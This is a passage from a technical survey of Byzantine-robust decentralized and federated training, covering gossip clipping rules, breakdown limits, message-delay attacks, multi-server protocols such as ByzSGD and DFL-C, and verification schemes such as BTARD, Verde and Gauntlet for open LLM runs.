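At ε = 1, the attack exactly cancels the honest neighbours' pull. A larger ε drives the nodes apart, and a smaller one is harder to detect. The attack leaves the honest nodes' average unchanged under plain gossip, but stops the nodes from approaching it.

No aggregation rule can solve this problem on this graph. Suppose A's nodes hold 0 and have two links to the outside. In one case, the first link leads to an honest group that holds 0, while V is on the second and imitates a group that holds 10. The honest average is 0. In the other case, V is on the first link and imitates a group that holds 0, while the second leads to an honest group that holds 10. The honest average is 5. A receives the same messages in both cases, so its answer is off by at least 2.5 in one of them. The argument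 holds for groups of any size, so one Byzantine node with two links can cause this error even among thousands of honest nodes.

### ClippedGossip

On better-connected graphs, He and colleagues limit how far each neighbour can pull a node:

$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\left(x_i + (x_j - x_i)\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau_i}{\|x_j - x_i\|}\right)\right)$$

This is centred clipping with the node's own model as the centre, which is safe because the node can rely on its own model. Unlike a trimmed mean, the rule discards a neighbour entirely only if τ<sub>i</sub> is zero.

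The radius τ<sub>i</sub> is harder to choose because the theorems require a value that depends on the distances to honest neighbours, and a node does not know which neighbours are honest. In practice, the node leaves out the most distant neighbours, up to a total weight of δ<sub>max</sub>, and sets τ<sub>i</sub> to the square root of the weighted sum of the remaining squared distances. This value is usually a little smaller than the theoretical radius and worked well in the experiments, but the theorems do not cover it.

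With the theoretical radius, one round multiplies the honest models' mean squared distance from their previous average by at most

$$(1 - \gamma + c\sqrt{\delta_{\max}})^2$$

for some constant c. The bound guarantees progress only if c√δ<sub>max</sub> is below γ. In the example, V has a seventh of a's weight, so √δ<sub>max</sub> is 0.38, while γ is at most 0.05.

For training, the nodes add worker momentum. The average squared gradient then approaches a floor of the order of δ<sub>max</sub>ζ²/γ², where ζ² bounds the average squared difference between an honest node's gradient and the honest average. Halving the spectral gap γ therefore quadruples the floor. He and colleagues give γ = 0.35 and δ<sub>max</sub> = 10% as an example where their method is provably robust. This holds only if c is below about 1.1, but their theorem does not specify c.

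### What the tests found

Lie He and colleagues first tested two groups of ten nodes joined by one link, with no attackers. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. With a geometric median, a trimmed mean or MOZI (a rule that also tests neighbours' models on local data), the first group reached only 50% accuracy, because its nodes discarded everything from the other group. ClippedGossip did as well as plain gossip. Adding a second link between the groups raised the spectral gap from 0.015 to 0.029 and sped up ClippedGossip, but left the other three rules at 50%.

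On CIFAR-10, the problem persisted even with identical data. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, the average model of each group was over 80% accurate, but the average of all the models was below 30% because the groups had found different solutions.

ClippedGossip was also consistently the best rule on two better-connected graphs with nine or ten honest nodes and two attackers, and the geometric median came second. But under the dissensus attack on two weakly linked groups, accuracy fell sharply as He and colleagues added attackers.

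Another test connected five honest nodes in a ring and gave one of them three Byzantine neighbours in addition to its two honest ones. ClippedGossip withstood the attack, while the trimmed mean and the geometric median failed. But all five honest nodes had the same kind of data, so each could have learned without its neighbours. The test therefore shows that clipping limits damage, but it doesn't show that nodes can cooperate when most of their neighbours are Byzantine.

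### The limit for any method

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, asked how many Byzantine neighbours any method can tolerate. Let b be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours of any honest node, with equal weights on all links. They prove that no method can guarantee to bring the honest nodes closer to their average on every graph with a given μ₂ unless

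$$2b < \mu_2$$

The proof adapts the earlier three-group argument by giving every node b links to each of the other two groups. The Byzantine group again agrees with each honest group in turn, so neither honest group can safely change its value. If all nodes are linked to one another, μ₂ equals h and the condition becomes the familiar n > 3f. The limit applies to the worst graph with a given μ₂, so some graphs may tolerate more.

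Gaucher and colleagues also propose the rule CS₊, which clips all differences to the length of the 2b-th longest one. A node can compute this length without knowing which neighbours are honest, and the guarantee holds if 4b < μ₂. ClippedGossip's guarantee has a stricter condition, roughly cb ≤ γμ₂, with a constant c that they describe as large. A version of CS₊ that knew which neighbours were honest would reach the limit of 2b, but they leave open whether a practical rule can.

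Repeated rounds of robust gossip bring the honest nodes' models closer together, but each round can also shift the average of those models slightly, and the shifts add up. After many rounds, the nodes may therefore agree closely on a model that is farther from the original average than their models were after one round.

Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack that has a longer time horizon than dissensus. It finds the weakest division of the honest subgraph and pushes the two sides apart. They tested it on 26 honest nodes in two groups, with each node linked to eight nodes in the other group. For this graph, μ₂ is 16, so the limit is seven Byzantine neighbours and the guarantee for CS₊ covers three. The new attack did more damage than dissensus to ClippedGossip and two other rules, while CS₊ was highly resilient. They ran each training experiment only once.

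Later work has added defences without closing this gap. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) combines clipping around a node's own model with random removal of links. On handwritten digits, it beat a trimmed mean by up to 4.3 percentage points under attacks designed to look ordinary. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) notes that gossip defences are limited on sparse graphs because they need many links to keep the honest nodes connected.

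### When neighbours' messages arrive late

All these guarantees assume synchronous rounds. To allow for late or silent neighbours, Gaucher and colleagues let each node continue once at most b messages are missing. This tightens the condition for CS₊ from 4b < μ₂ to 8b < μ₂, or to about 6.8b < μ₂ with a more careful proof. In the example with the two groups of five, suppose each node has at most one Byzantine neighbour and k links to the other group. Then μ₂ is 2k for k up to 4.

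| Guarantee | Links each node needs to the other group |
|---|---|
| Limit for any method, synchronous | 2 |
| CS₊, synchronous | 3 |
| CS₊, messages may be late | 4 |

In research on resilient consensus, a node handles delay by using the latest value it has from each neighbour instead of waiting for messages from the current round. Delays must be bounded, though nobody needs to know the bound, so the network is partially synchronous rather than asynchronous.

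Dibaji and Ishii study vehicles that observe one another's positions, so an attacker can equivocate only if observations are delayed. Suppose f = 1, honest node P is at 0 and honest node R is at 10. Both see the attacker and an honest node that stays at 5. The attacker alternates between 0 and 10. If P's view of the attacker is one step late whenever the attacker is at 10, and R's view is one step late whenever it is at 0, P always sees the attacker at 0 and R always sees it at 10. P then discards the 5 as the only value above its own and R discards it as the only value below, so neither ever moves. Without the delays, P would see the attacker at 10 in every other step, discard that value and move towards 5.

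Delays call for a denser graph in this setting. Dibaji and Ishii's synchronous condition is (f + 1, f + 1)-robustness, which means that for any two non-overlapping sets of nodes, either every node in one of the sets has at least f + 1 neighbours outside its own set, or at least f + 1 nodes across the two sets do. They prove that (2f + 1)-robustness is enough when there are delays.

In *Asynchronous Approximate Byzantine Consensus*, Yuan and Ishii (2024) later found a weaker sufficient condition, which they call (f + 1)-strict robustness. It requires the graph to remain (f + 1)-robust after any set of nodes that could be Byzantine is removed.

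| Attackers | Synchronous | Delays with an unknown limit |
|---|---|---|
| Send everyone the same value | (f + 1, f + 1)-robust | (f + 1)-strictly robust is enough |
| May equivocate | (f + 1)-strictly robust | (f + 1)-strictly robust |

The condition is necessary and sufficient for agreement when attackers equivocate, with or without bounded delays, though delays slow convergence. But these methods only bring the nodes to some common value within the range of the honest starting values. That value may not be near the average, so the result does not carry over directly to training.

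Yuan and Ishii also let nodes relay messages, which allows sparser graphs. A Byzantine relay can alter what it passes on, so a node discards extreme values that f nodes could together have falsified. Even with unlimited relaying, the graph must stay connected after any 2f nodes are removed. The example with V fails this condition because removing a and V disconnects the graph.

### Delaying the only link

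An adversary can separate the two groups without controlling any node. Suppose all ten nodes are honest, A's data points are all 0 and B's are all 10, so the best common model is 5. With plain gossip and a step size of 0.01, A's models settle at an average of 4.2 and B's at 5.8, because training keeps moving each group toward its own data and the single link between them reduces the gap only slowly. The adversary then holds back every message between a and b, and each of these nodes uses its own model in place of the missing one.

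| Rounds since the delay began | Average model in A | Average model in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 9.97 |

After 500 rounds, the groups' models are almost the same as they would be without the link between them. If node a waits for a delayed message from node b, a's neighbours soon wait for a, and all ten nodes stop. If a continues without it, the graph is partitioned for as long as the delay lasts.

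Reusing old messages can be worse than ignoring them. Suppose every model starts at 20 and the delay begins after the first exchange. If a and b keep using the 20 they received from each other, A settles near 15 and B near 17, although all the data lie between 0 and 10.

In this simple model the damage is reversible. Once current messages get through again, the groups return to within 0.1 of their earlier averages in about 60 rounds. Neural networks may not recover so easily, since the two groups can reach different solutions whose average is useless, as happened in the CIFAR-10 test. He et al. recommend adding random links to a weakly connected graph. The extra links also make a partition harder to cause, because the adversary must delay every link between the groups at once.

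## Untrusted servers and exact agreement on one model

Peers can train without a server, but this requires extra messages or extra links. Most other defences keep a server and assume it is honest. An adversary who controls the server can ignore every update and send the workers any model, so robust aggregation gives no protection.

One remedy is to run several servers and assume that at most a minority are Byzantine. The honest servers must then keep their copies of the model close to each other. They can let the copies differ slightly and periodically bring them closer, or agree on exactly the same model in every round.

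### ByzSGD: several servers with slightly different models

In *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) let the servers' copies of the model differ. The classical alternative, state machine replication, keeps the copies identical by having all servers agree on the order of every update. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider this impractical for training because servers would have to keep exchanging vectors of up to several hundred megabytes. They argue that SGD needs only a good final model, which is easier to achieve than consensus.

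Their algorithm, ByzSGD, works as follows.

1. All honest servers start from the same random model, which they generate from a shared seed.
2. In each step, every server sends its model to every worker. A worker waits for all but f of the servers' models, takes their coordinate-wise median and computes a gradient there.
3. The worker sends this gradient to every server. Each server waits for all but f of the workers' gradients, combines them by minimum-diameter averaging, and updates its own model.
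4. Every T steps, the servers also exchange models, and each adopts the median of those it receives.

Here f is the number of Byzantine machines in a group, and it may differ between servers and workers. Most of the models a worker receives are honest, so each coordinate of the median lies within the range of the honest models' values. The honest servers' models still drift apart because different gradients reach each server first. The exchange in step 4, which ran every 333 steps in the experiments, is meant to bring them back together.

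ByzSGD needs at least 3f + 1 workers and 3f + 2 servers. The extra server is supposed to keep the median away from the most extreme honest value, so that each exchange narrows the range.

### Which honest servers hear one another

An adversary that schedules messages can prevent this narrowing. Suppose there are five servers and one parameter. Honest servers A1 and A2 hold 0, honest servers B1 and B2 hold 10, and V is Byzantine. Each server waits for four models, including its own. The adversary lets only one of the two 10s reach A1 and A2 in time, and V sends them 0. They have 0, 0, 0 and 10, so they stay at 0. B1 and B2 receive one 0 in time and a 10 from V, so they stay at 10. The adversary can alternate which message it delays, so that the models never get closer even though every honest server regularly receives models from every other.

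The convergence theorem excludes this schedule by assuming that no partition among the honest servers lasts for ever, and that every possible pattern of which servers receive messages from which others occurs with a probability of at least some ρ > 0. Eventually, each honest server receives the four honest models first, so all four compute the median of 0, 0, 10 and 10, which is 5, and agree. ByzSGD therefore tolerates random delays of any length, but its guarantee does not cover an asynchronous network in which the adversary chooses the schedule. Averaging agreement needs no such assumption, but it requires either more than 6f nodes or reliable broadcast.

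A further condition limits what the theorem proves. At every honest server's model θ, the gradient of the loss L must satisfy

$$\|\nabla L(\theta)\| \;\ge\; 9\,h\,\sigma' + \frac{C\,d\,l^2}{\rho}$$

where h is the number of honest workers, σ′ bounds the error of a gradient estimate, d is the number of parameters, l is a constant that limits how quickly the loss changes, and C is an unspecified constant. The theorem concludes that the gradient shrinks to zero, but this condition fails before it gets there. The proof thus supports progress only until the gradient reaches the level on the right. That level may be high. With five servers, each honest one can hear from two or three of the other three, which gives 4 possibilities per server and 256 patterns in all. So ρ is at most 1/256, and for a network with 79,510 parameters d/ρ is at least 20 million.

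The experiments are more encouraging. El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with up to 20 workers and six servers. Without attackers, ordinary training reached 60% accuracy in 268 seconds. The slowest version of ByzSGD took about 32% longer, and final accuracy was around 5% lower. Measured in updates per second, the overhead ranged from 28% to 220% for the asynchronous version. This is unsurprising, because with six servers every worker sends and receives six vectors per step instead of one.

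ByzSGD also trained well when one Byzantine server reversed its model, replaced it with random numbers, set a tenth of the parameters to zero or multiplied each parameter by 1.035. None of these attacks combined false models with chosen delays, as the attack in the five-server example did.

*LiuBei*, from *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, reduces the traffic by having each worker download a single model and check it with two filters. The first applies Kardam's smoothness test, and the second rejects a model that is too far from the worker's own forecast of it. If the model fails, the worker tries another server, so it needs at most f + 1 downloads. The forecast assumes that an honest server has already used the worker's last gradient, so LiuBei needs a synchronous network. It also needs 3f + 1 servers and 2f + 1 workers.

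LiuBei processed up to 70% more updates per second than an earlier asynchronous method, but its distance filter is loose. With 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, and an exchange between servers every 333 steps, the filter's limit is at least 375 times the length of a gradient step. El-Mhamdi and colleagues later merged LiuBei into the ByzSGD paper as the synchronous version.

### How a partially synchronous protocol reaches exact agreement

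Servers need a consensus protocol to hold identical models. Dufay and colleagues explain that most partially synchronous protocols divide time into *views*, each led by one participant. A simplified version for four servers, one of them Byzantine, works as follows.

1. The leader proposes a list of updates from which to compute the next model.
2. Each honest server votes for at most one proposal per view. Three signed votes form a certificate.
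3. A server that sees the certificate locks onto the proposal and votes for it again. Three of these second votes make the decision final.
4. If a server's timer runs out first, the server moves to the next view, which has a new leader. A locked server votes for a different proposal only if that proposal has a certificate from a later view than its own lock.

Any two groups of three servers share at least two members, and at least one of them is honest, so two conflicting proposals cannot both get a certificate in the same view. Once a decision is final, at least two honest servers have locked onto it. Any later group of three includes at least one of those servers, so no conflicting proposal can get enough votes.

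These arguments do not rely on timing, so they hold however long messages take. If a timer is too short, the servers waste a view but do not make a wrong decision. HotStuff, a widely used protocol, lengthens its timers exponentially, so once delays settle, the timers eventually become long enough for an honest leader to finish. The protocol is consistent with the 1985 impossibility theorem because it does not guarantee progress before delays settle.

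Many blockchains work this way, and some federated systems, such as *Fantastyc* (2024), use a blockchain to coordinate their servers. *Fantastyc*'s experiments compare the length of its rounds with that of a single server whose clients are spread across several regions, and measure the delay due to the blockchain separately. The paper notes that rounds of federated learning can be long anyway, so extra delay is not a strict constraint. This argument is good for phones, which may take minutes to train a model, but weaker for fast machines in a data centre.

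The amount of data needed to agree on a model is not necessarily an obstacle. According to Dufay and colleagues, any protocol that tolerates f Byzantine participants must send at least on the order of fL bits to agree on a value of L bits. With 100 participants, f = 33 and a 90-megabyte model, fL is about 3 gigabytes, which is less than the 9 gigabytes it takes to send the model to all 100. But if every participant has to receive everyone else's update, collecting the updates takes about 900 gigabytes per round.

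### Identical models in an asynchronous network

Li and colleagues designed DFL-C for groups such as robots or sensors that must classify the same object in the same way. Every node can message every other node, and fewer than a third of them are Byzantine. Each round has three stages.

1. Each node trains the shared model on its own data and sends its update by reliable broadcast, so a Byzantine node cannot get different versions accepted.
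2. The nodes vote on which updates to include, until all honest nodes have the same list of at least n − f updates.
3. Each node applies the same aggregation rule to the same list and gets exactly the same model.

Most updates on the list are honest. Li and colleagues do not discuss the 1985 theorem, but their protocol avoids it by using randomness and finishes in constant time on average.

The aggregation rule weights each update by a trust score. Nodes gain trust if their updates resemble others and change little from round to round, and temporarily lose all of it if they equivocate. This rule has two weaknesses described earlier. An honest node with unusual data looks suspicious, and a Byzantine node that repeats the same false vector looks stable. A node also loses a fifth of its score when its update misses the list, so an adversary that delays an honest node's updates for ten rounds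 reduces that node's score to 11% of the original.

Li and colleagues compared DFL-C with BALANCE, a peer-to-peer defence in which nodes end up with different models. The table shows the accuracy with ten nodes, some of which had flipped the labels of their training data.

| Images and data split | DFL-C | BALANCE, average | BALANCE, worst to best node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, similar data | 88.6% | 82% | 75% to 87% |
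| Clothing, very different data | 68.3% | 55% | 35% to 69% |
| CIFAR-10, similar data | 55.9% | 51% | 43% to 56% |
| CIFAR-10, very different data | 45.7% | 36% | 19% to 48% |

The best BALANCE node did about as well as DFL-C, but the worst did far worse. Agreement therefore mainly helps the nodes that would otherwise perform poorly. Part of the gain may come from wider communication, since each BALANCE node received messages from only five neighbours.

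Reaching agreement took tens of milliseconds for a small neural network and from seconds to tens of seconds for ResNet models. Li and colleagues call this minimal compared with training time, which is true on Raspberry Pi computers, where a round of training took one to four hours. On machines with GPUs, training took only 3 to 10 seconds, so agreeing on a large model could take longer than training it. The tests involved at most 13 nodes, and the total number of messages grows quickly as the number of nodes increases.

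### Synchronous rounds on an asynchronous network

Del Pozzo and colleagues replace the server with several aggregators, fewer than a third of which may be Byzantine. They want to run ordinary federated averaging in rounds even when messages take arbitrarily long, and to hide each client's update from the aggregators. In each round, a public function assigns every client to one aggregator, which coordinates the clients assigned to it.

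1. Each client trains the model it has received, adds some noise to its update, and hides the result behind a random mask. It splits the mask into encrypted shares, one for each aggregator.
2. The coordinator chooses a fixed number of clients from its group and asks the other aggregators for the sums of those clients' shares. With enough replies, it can remove the combined mask from the sum of the updates, but not the mask of any single client.
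3. The aggregators exchange these group sums. Each waits for sums from all but f aggregators and uses them to update its model.
4. The other aggregators check the calculation and sign the result. Clients accept only a model with enough signatures.

The signatures stop a Byzantine aggregator from following the protocol during a round and then sending clients a fabricated model. The thresholds also protect privacy. If a coordinator could obtain two sums over slightly different sets of clients, subtracting them might expose one client's update. But removing a mask requires shares from all but f aggregators, and any two sets of that many aggregators have an honest member in common. Honest aggregators help unmask only one set of clients per group and round, so the coordinator cannot obtain both sums for the same group in the same round.

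Del Pozzo and colleagues avoid conflict with the 1985 theorem by not requiring consensus, so honest aggregators can hold different certified models. For example, if four groups' average updates are 2, 4, 6 and 8, one aggregator may miss the 8 and use an average of 4, while another misses the 2 and uses 6. Unlike ByzSGD, the basic version of the protocol never averages the models, and relies on reshuffling the clients every round to keep them aligned.

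To test how the protocol handles slow clients, Del Pozzo and colleagues gave fast clients the digits 0 to 4 and slow clients the digits 5 to 9. Accuracy was about 50% when the server used the earliest updates, and rose to 98% when it favoured clients it had previously left out. The test used one honest aggregator and random delays, so it provides little evidence about Byzantine aggregators or deliberate delays.

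Masking also makes it hard to drop the assumption that clients never send false updates, because robust aggregation rules need to compare the individual updates that the masks hide.

### Giskard: a private median in a synchronous network

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) combines privacy with robustness by computing a coordinate-wise median without revealing anyone's vector. It finds the median through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose five participants hold 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, and everyone knows the values lie between 0 and 16.

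| Question | Participants answering yes | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Is your value at most 8? | 4 | 0 to 8 |
| Is it at most 4? | 3 | 0 to 4 |
| Is it at most 2? | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Is it at most 3? | 2 | 3 to 4 |

The result is the midpoint, 3.5, which is within half a unit of the true median. Small committees arranged in a tree add up the answers in secret-shared form, so nobody sees an individual answer. The top committee adds noise and publishes only the total. The committees also check that each hidden answer is 0 or 1, so a Byzantine participant can change a count by at most one.

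Giskard gives every participant the same result, but it works only if the network is synchronous and fewer than a quarter of participants are Byzantine. The 1985 theorem does not apply to it because delays have a known limit. If a late answer counted as 0, as an invalid one does, an adversary could delay the answers to the first question from the participants holding 1 and 2. Only two yes answers would then count, and the search would continue between 8 and 16 and never find the median, which is 4.

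Giskard also requires a very large amount of traffic. Touat and colleagues calculate that finding the median of a single parameter with ten questions takes up to 392 gigabytes per participant with 1,000 participants, a tenth of them Byzantine. With a million participants, it takes 1.99 terabytes. A design with a single committee needs up to 722 times as much traffic with a million participants, even if only 1% of them are Byzantine. But Giskard's traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so even with 1,000 participants, a tenth of them Byzantine, a network with 79,510 parameters would need up to about 31 petabytes per participant for each aggregation.

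Touat and colleagues therefore simulated the training without the cryptography. With 25 of 100 participants using inner-product manipulation, accuracy on handwritten digits was 96% when participants' data differed moderately and 18% when it differed greatly, so the median remains weak on uneven data even when updates are kept secret.

### What exact agreement is worth

When all nodes apply the same rule to the same list of updates, they behave like a single honest server. Their models do not drift apart, even if Byzantine nodes equivocate. Designers can therefore reuse the guarantees for server-based aggregation, adjusted for up to f missing updates.

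Nodes can still agree exactly on a bad model. If the nodes in DFL-C took a plain average, a single Byzantine update on the agreed list could make all of them adopt the adversary's model. Li and colleagues tested plain averaging with the same consensus protocol. It did about as well as DFL-C against equivocation, where a Byzantine node sends different updates to different nodes, but clearly worse when attackers flipped their labels. Consensus prevents equivocation, but only the aggregation rule can limit the harm from a false update that every node receives.

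Exact agreement does not recover missing data either. It is a stricter form of averaging agreement, so the same lower bound on error applies. In the earlier example, where seven honest nodes hold 0 and two hold 10, an exact protocol would also have to output 0 instead of the honest average, 2.2.

Whether exact agreement is worth the extra time depends on when the models have to be identical. Robots that classify objects while they are still learning may need it in every round. If people will use the model only after training, the nodes can keep their copies approximately equal and run consensus once, on the final model. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, that would add seconds or tens of seconds to the whole run instead of to every round.

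## Recomputing work and setting deadlines in open training runs

Exact agreement gives every honest node the same list of updates, but the nodes must still decide which updates to trust. If everyone can access the training data, they can check an update by repeating the computation and seeing whether the result matches, as well as by comparing it with other updates.

### Checking the computation

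In the earlier example with the data points 0, 0, 0 and 10, a server that saw only the gradients could not determine whether the fourth client's −7.5 at x = 2.5 was honest. Now suppose the data are public and a public random seed assigned the 10 to that client. Anyone can compute 2.5 − 10 = −7.5 and confirm the gradient. The same check exposes a client that holds a 0 and sends 2.4 instead of 2.5, even though a statistical filter would almost certainly accept the 2.4.

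Recomputation fails when data are private because the checker cannot repeat the work without seeing the data. Even if a client revealed its data to an auditor, a matching gradient would not show that the data are genuine, since a poisoner could invent the data point 34 and send the correct gradient for it.

The checker also needs the same version of the model that the worker used. That is easy when training proceeds in rounds, but in asynchronous SGD someone would have to store every version until the last gradient computed on it had arrived.

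### Random checks and bans

Repeating all the work would double the computation in training, so Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) check only a random sample in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*. Their protocol, BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce), needs no server. It splits every gradient into n parts and has each node aggregate one of them.

1. A public seed determines each node's batch. The node computes its gradient and broadcasts a hash of each part, a short fingerprint that commits it to the gradient without revealing it.
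2. Each node sends the first part to node 1, the second to node 2, and so on. The recipients apply centred clipping, repeat it until the result stops changing, and send the result to everyone.
3. The nodes jointly draw a random number. Each one commits to a random string before anyone reveals theirs, so nobody can steer the draw.
4. The number selects m validators and m nodes for them to check. A validator recomputes the other node's last gradient instead of computing a new one of its own.
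5. If the hashes differ, the validator accuses the node. All the others then repeat the computation and ban whichever of the two was wrong.

A Byzantine node can also cheat when it aggregates. Centred clipping adjusts its result until the differences between the updates and the result, each shortened to at most the clipping radius, add up to zero. The nodes use this to check the aggregator's result. Suppose three nodes send 2, 4 and 9, and the clipping radius is 3. The correct result is 4.5, because the shortened differences are −2.5, −0.5 and 3 (shortened from 4.5), which add up to zero. If the aggregator announces 6, the shortened differences are −3, −2 and 3, which add up to −2. For long vectors, each node broadcasts one number, the component of its shortened difference along the same random direction, and everyone checks that these numbers add up to zero. An accomplice could send a false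 number to hide the error, but validators can recompute that number too.

Each node therefore transfers about as much data as in ordinary averaging, plus an amount on the order of n² that does not depend on model size.

When one of 16 nodes acts as validator and seven of the 16 are Byzantine, an honest node checks a Byzantine one in about 26% of steps. If all the attackers cheat in every step, removing them takes about 37 steps on average, including ten for the last one. An attacker that cheats less often stays in the run longer, but the expected number of times it can cheat is still limited.

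That limit removes the error floor. To bring the squared gradient down to ε², BTARD needs a number of steps of the order of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\varepsilon^4} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{f\,n\,\sigma^2}{m\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where f is the initial number of Byzantine nodes and σ² measures the gradient noise. The first two terms are the cost of training without attackers. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 16 but the third, which is due to the attackers, only by 4, so at high accuracy the attackers cost almost nothing. With worker momentum and centred clipping, by contrast, the attackers add a term of fσ²/(nε⁴), which is f times the first term however small ε becomes. BTARD does better because it can identify attackers and exclude them, whereas an aggregation rule has to tolerate them throughout the run.

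The proof assumes that the same nodes are Byzantine throughout, that all nodes sample from the full dataset, and that at most a tenth of the nodes computing gradients are Byzantine. In a run with 64 nodes, four of them validators, this means at most six can be Byzantine.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested far larger shares of attackers. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 16 nodes, seven of which began attacking at step 1,000. With strong clipping and one validator, training recovered from every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two validators (an eighth of the computing power). BTARD usually banned the attackers within 150 steps. Centred clipping and the two medians, each run on a trusted server, failed against most of the attacks, but they faced all seven attackers until the end of training. In a larger test, 31 of 64 machines attacked the training of a language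 model. BTARD banned all 31 within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal course after about 150 steps. The researchers ran this test only once for each of two attacks.

A banned attacker can return under a new name, so Gorbunov and colleagues suggest using a newcomer's gradients only after the newcomer has passed T random checks in a row. If an attacker splits one GPU equally between two identities, the chance that either passes ten checks in a row is only about 1 in 500, so false identities give little advantage. They offer this rule as a heuristic, without a full proof.

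### A referee that cannot train the model

When a validator in BTARD accuses a node, everyone else has to recompute a whole gradient. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) settles disputes with much less computation. A client gives the same training job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong.

1. The providers send hashes of the model at regular intervals. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes diverge, and the providers repeat that interval with closer checkpoints until a single training step remains.
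2. A training step is a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications. The providers send hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
3. The referee performs that one operation and rejects the provider whose output is wrong.

In a job of 8,000 steps with 20 intervals at each level, the disputed stretch shrinks to 400 steps, then 20, then one. The providers repeat only about 5% of the training, and the referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A cheating provider cannot change its account between the two stages, because the hashes from the first commit it to the details it must reveal in the second.

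The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest, a much weaker requirement than an honest majority. But if all the providers return the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. The method also at least doubles the total computation, but Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof of correct training would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the training itself.

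### When honest machines get different numbers

Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.00 + 0.008, which rounds to 1.01. GPUs divide long sums among many parallel threads, and different models of GPU divide them differently. Two honest machines can therefore produce slightly different gradients, which have completely different hashes. The referee would then reject whichever honest provider added in a different order from the referee.

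Accepting small differences would solve this, but it would also let a Byzantine provider hide small false shifts. Arun and colleagues instead wrote RepOps, a library that makes all hardware add numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, for example, the GPU can still compute different entries in parallel, but it adds the terms of each entry one by one.

This slows training. A Llama language model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the smaller T4. RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, while each participant in the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B run needed at least eight GPUs. Exact recomputation at that scale needs software that Arun and colleagues leave to future work.

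BTARD compares hashes too, so different hardware could lead it to ban honest nodes. Its language-model test avoided the problem because all 16 machines had the same type of GPU.

### How open runs judge contributions

Training runs that admit strangers have to judge their work. Several large runs over the internet have avoided this by admitting only approved participants. According to Lidin and colleagues, these include INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters and up to 14 nodes, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion parameters.

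Anyone could help train Templar-1B, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, the scoring system used in the training run. Participants train on public data and upload their updates to cloud storage, and a validator scores them.

1. In each round, it picks five participants at random and measures how much each update lowers the loss on a random sample of data. It ranks the five and adjusts their long-term ratings, much as a gaming league does after a match.
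2. It also measures how much each update lowers the loss on the data it assigned to that participant. An honest participant's update should help more there than on other data, while a copied update should not.
3. It checks a larger group for punctuality, correct format and an up-to-date model.
4. It combines the results into one score. The 15 participants with the highest scores contribute to the next model with equal weight, and the scores also determine how much cryptocurrency each participant earns.

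Gauntlet therefore checks whether an update is useful, not whether the participant followed a prescribed computation. This avoids the rounding problem and lets participants improve on the standard procedure, for example by processing more data. Over 20,000 rounds, Templar-1B learned faster at first than a conventional baseline and finished about level with it. However, the scoring does not test for backdoors, and an update can plant one while still lowering the loss on ordinary text.

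Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the validator may overlook some malicious behaviour, and that a bad update can do damage before the sender's score falls. They limit the damage by scaling all updates to the same length, which they say greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine participants. They do not describe a specific attack on the live run or say how many participants were Byzantine.

Gauntlet also selected the contributors to Covenant-72B, which trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. On average, 24.4 participants were active in a round and 16.9 contributed. The organisers kept more participants active than they needed so that a spare could replace anyone who left, so the other 7.5 were not necessarily hostile. Lidin and colleagues mention filtering out suspected copies but report no particular attack. They counted at least 70 different accounts over the run and call this a lower limit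 on the number of participants, since an account can change hands. But the true number may be lower, because one owner can also hold several accounts.

Other projects combine checks with payment. In the *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), validators continually measure each participant's contribution and pay in proportion to it, whereas an earlier version of the network rewarded only the winner. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), from Prime Intellect, uses strangers' machines to generate text for training a model by reinforcement learning. Each machine commits to a record of its computation, which a verifier can check up to 100 times faster than the machine produced the text. Verifiers can sample batches at random, reward valid work and penalise invalid work.

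Such penalties have to be large if checks are rare. Suppose honest work costs 80% of the reward, fake work costs nothing, and verifiers check a tenth of all batches. Honest work then pays better only if the penalty exceeds seven times the reward. Such a penalty deters people who want money, but not an adversary willing to pay to damage the model.

### Deadlines that remove honest nodes

These checks apply only to work that arrives, so systems also need a rule for work that doesn't. They usually set a deadline and penalise participants who miss it, which assumes a synchronous network.

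In BTARD, a node that fails to send data before a timeout violates the protocol. Only the intended recipient notices the failure, so the other nodes cannot tell whether the sender withheld the data or the recipient is lying. BTARD therefore lets any node have another removed without proof, but the accuser is removed too. Gorbunov and colleagues argue that each such pair of removals includes at least one Byzantine node and at most one honest one, so a Byzantine minority can only become smaller.

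That argument fails if an adversary can delay messages. Suppose 7 of 16 nodes are Byzantine, and the adversary holds back one message between two honest nodes until the timeout. The recipient then reports the sender, as the protocol requires, and both honest nodes leave the run.

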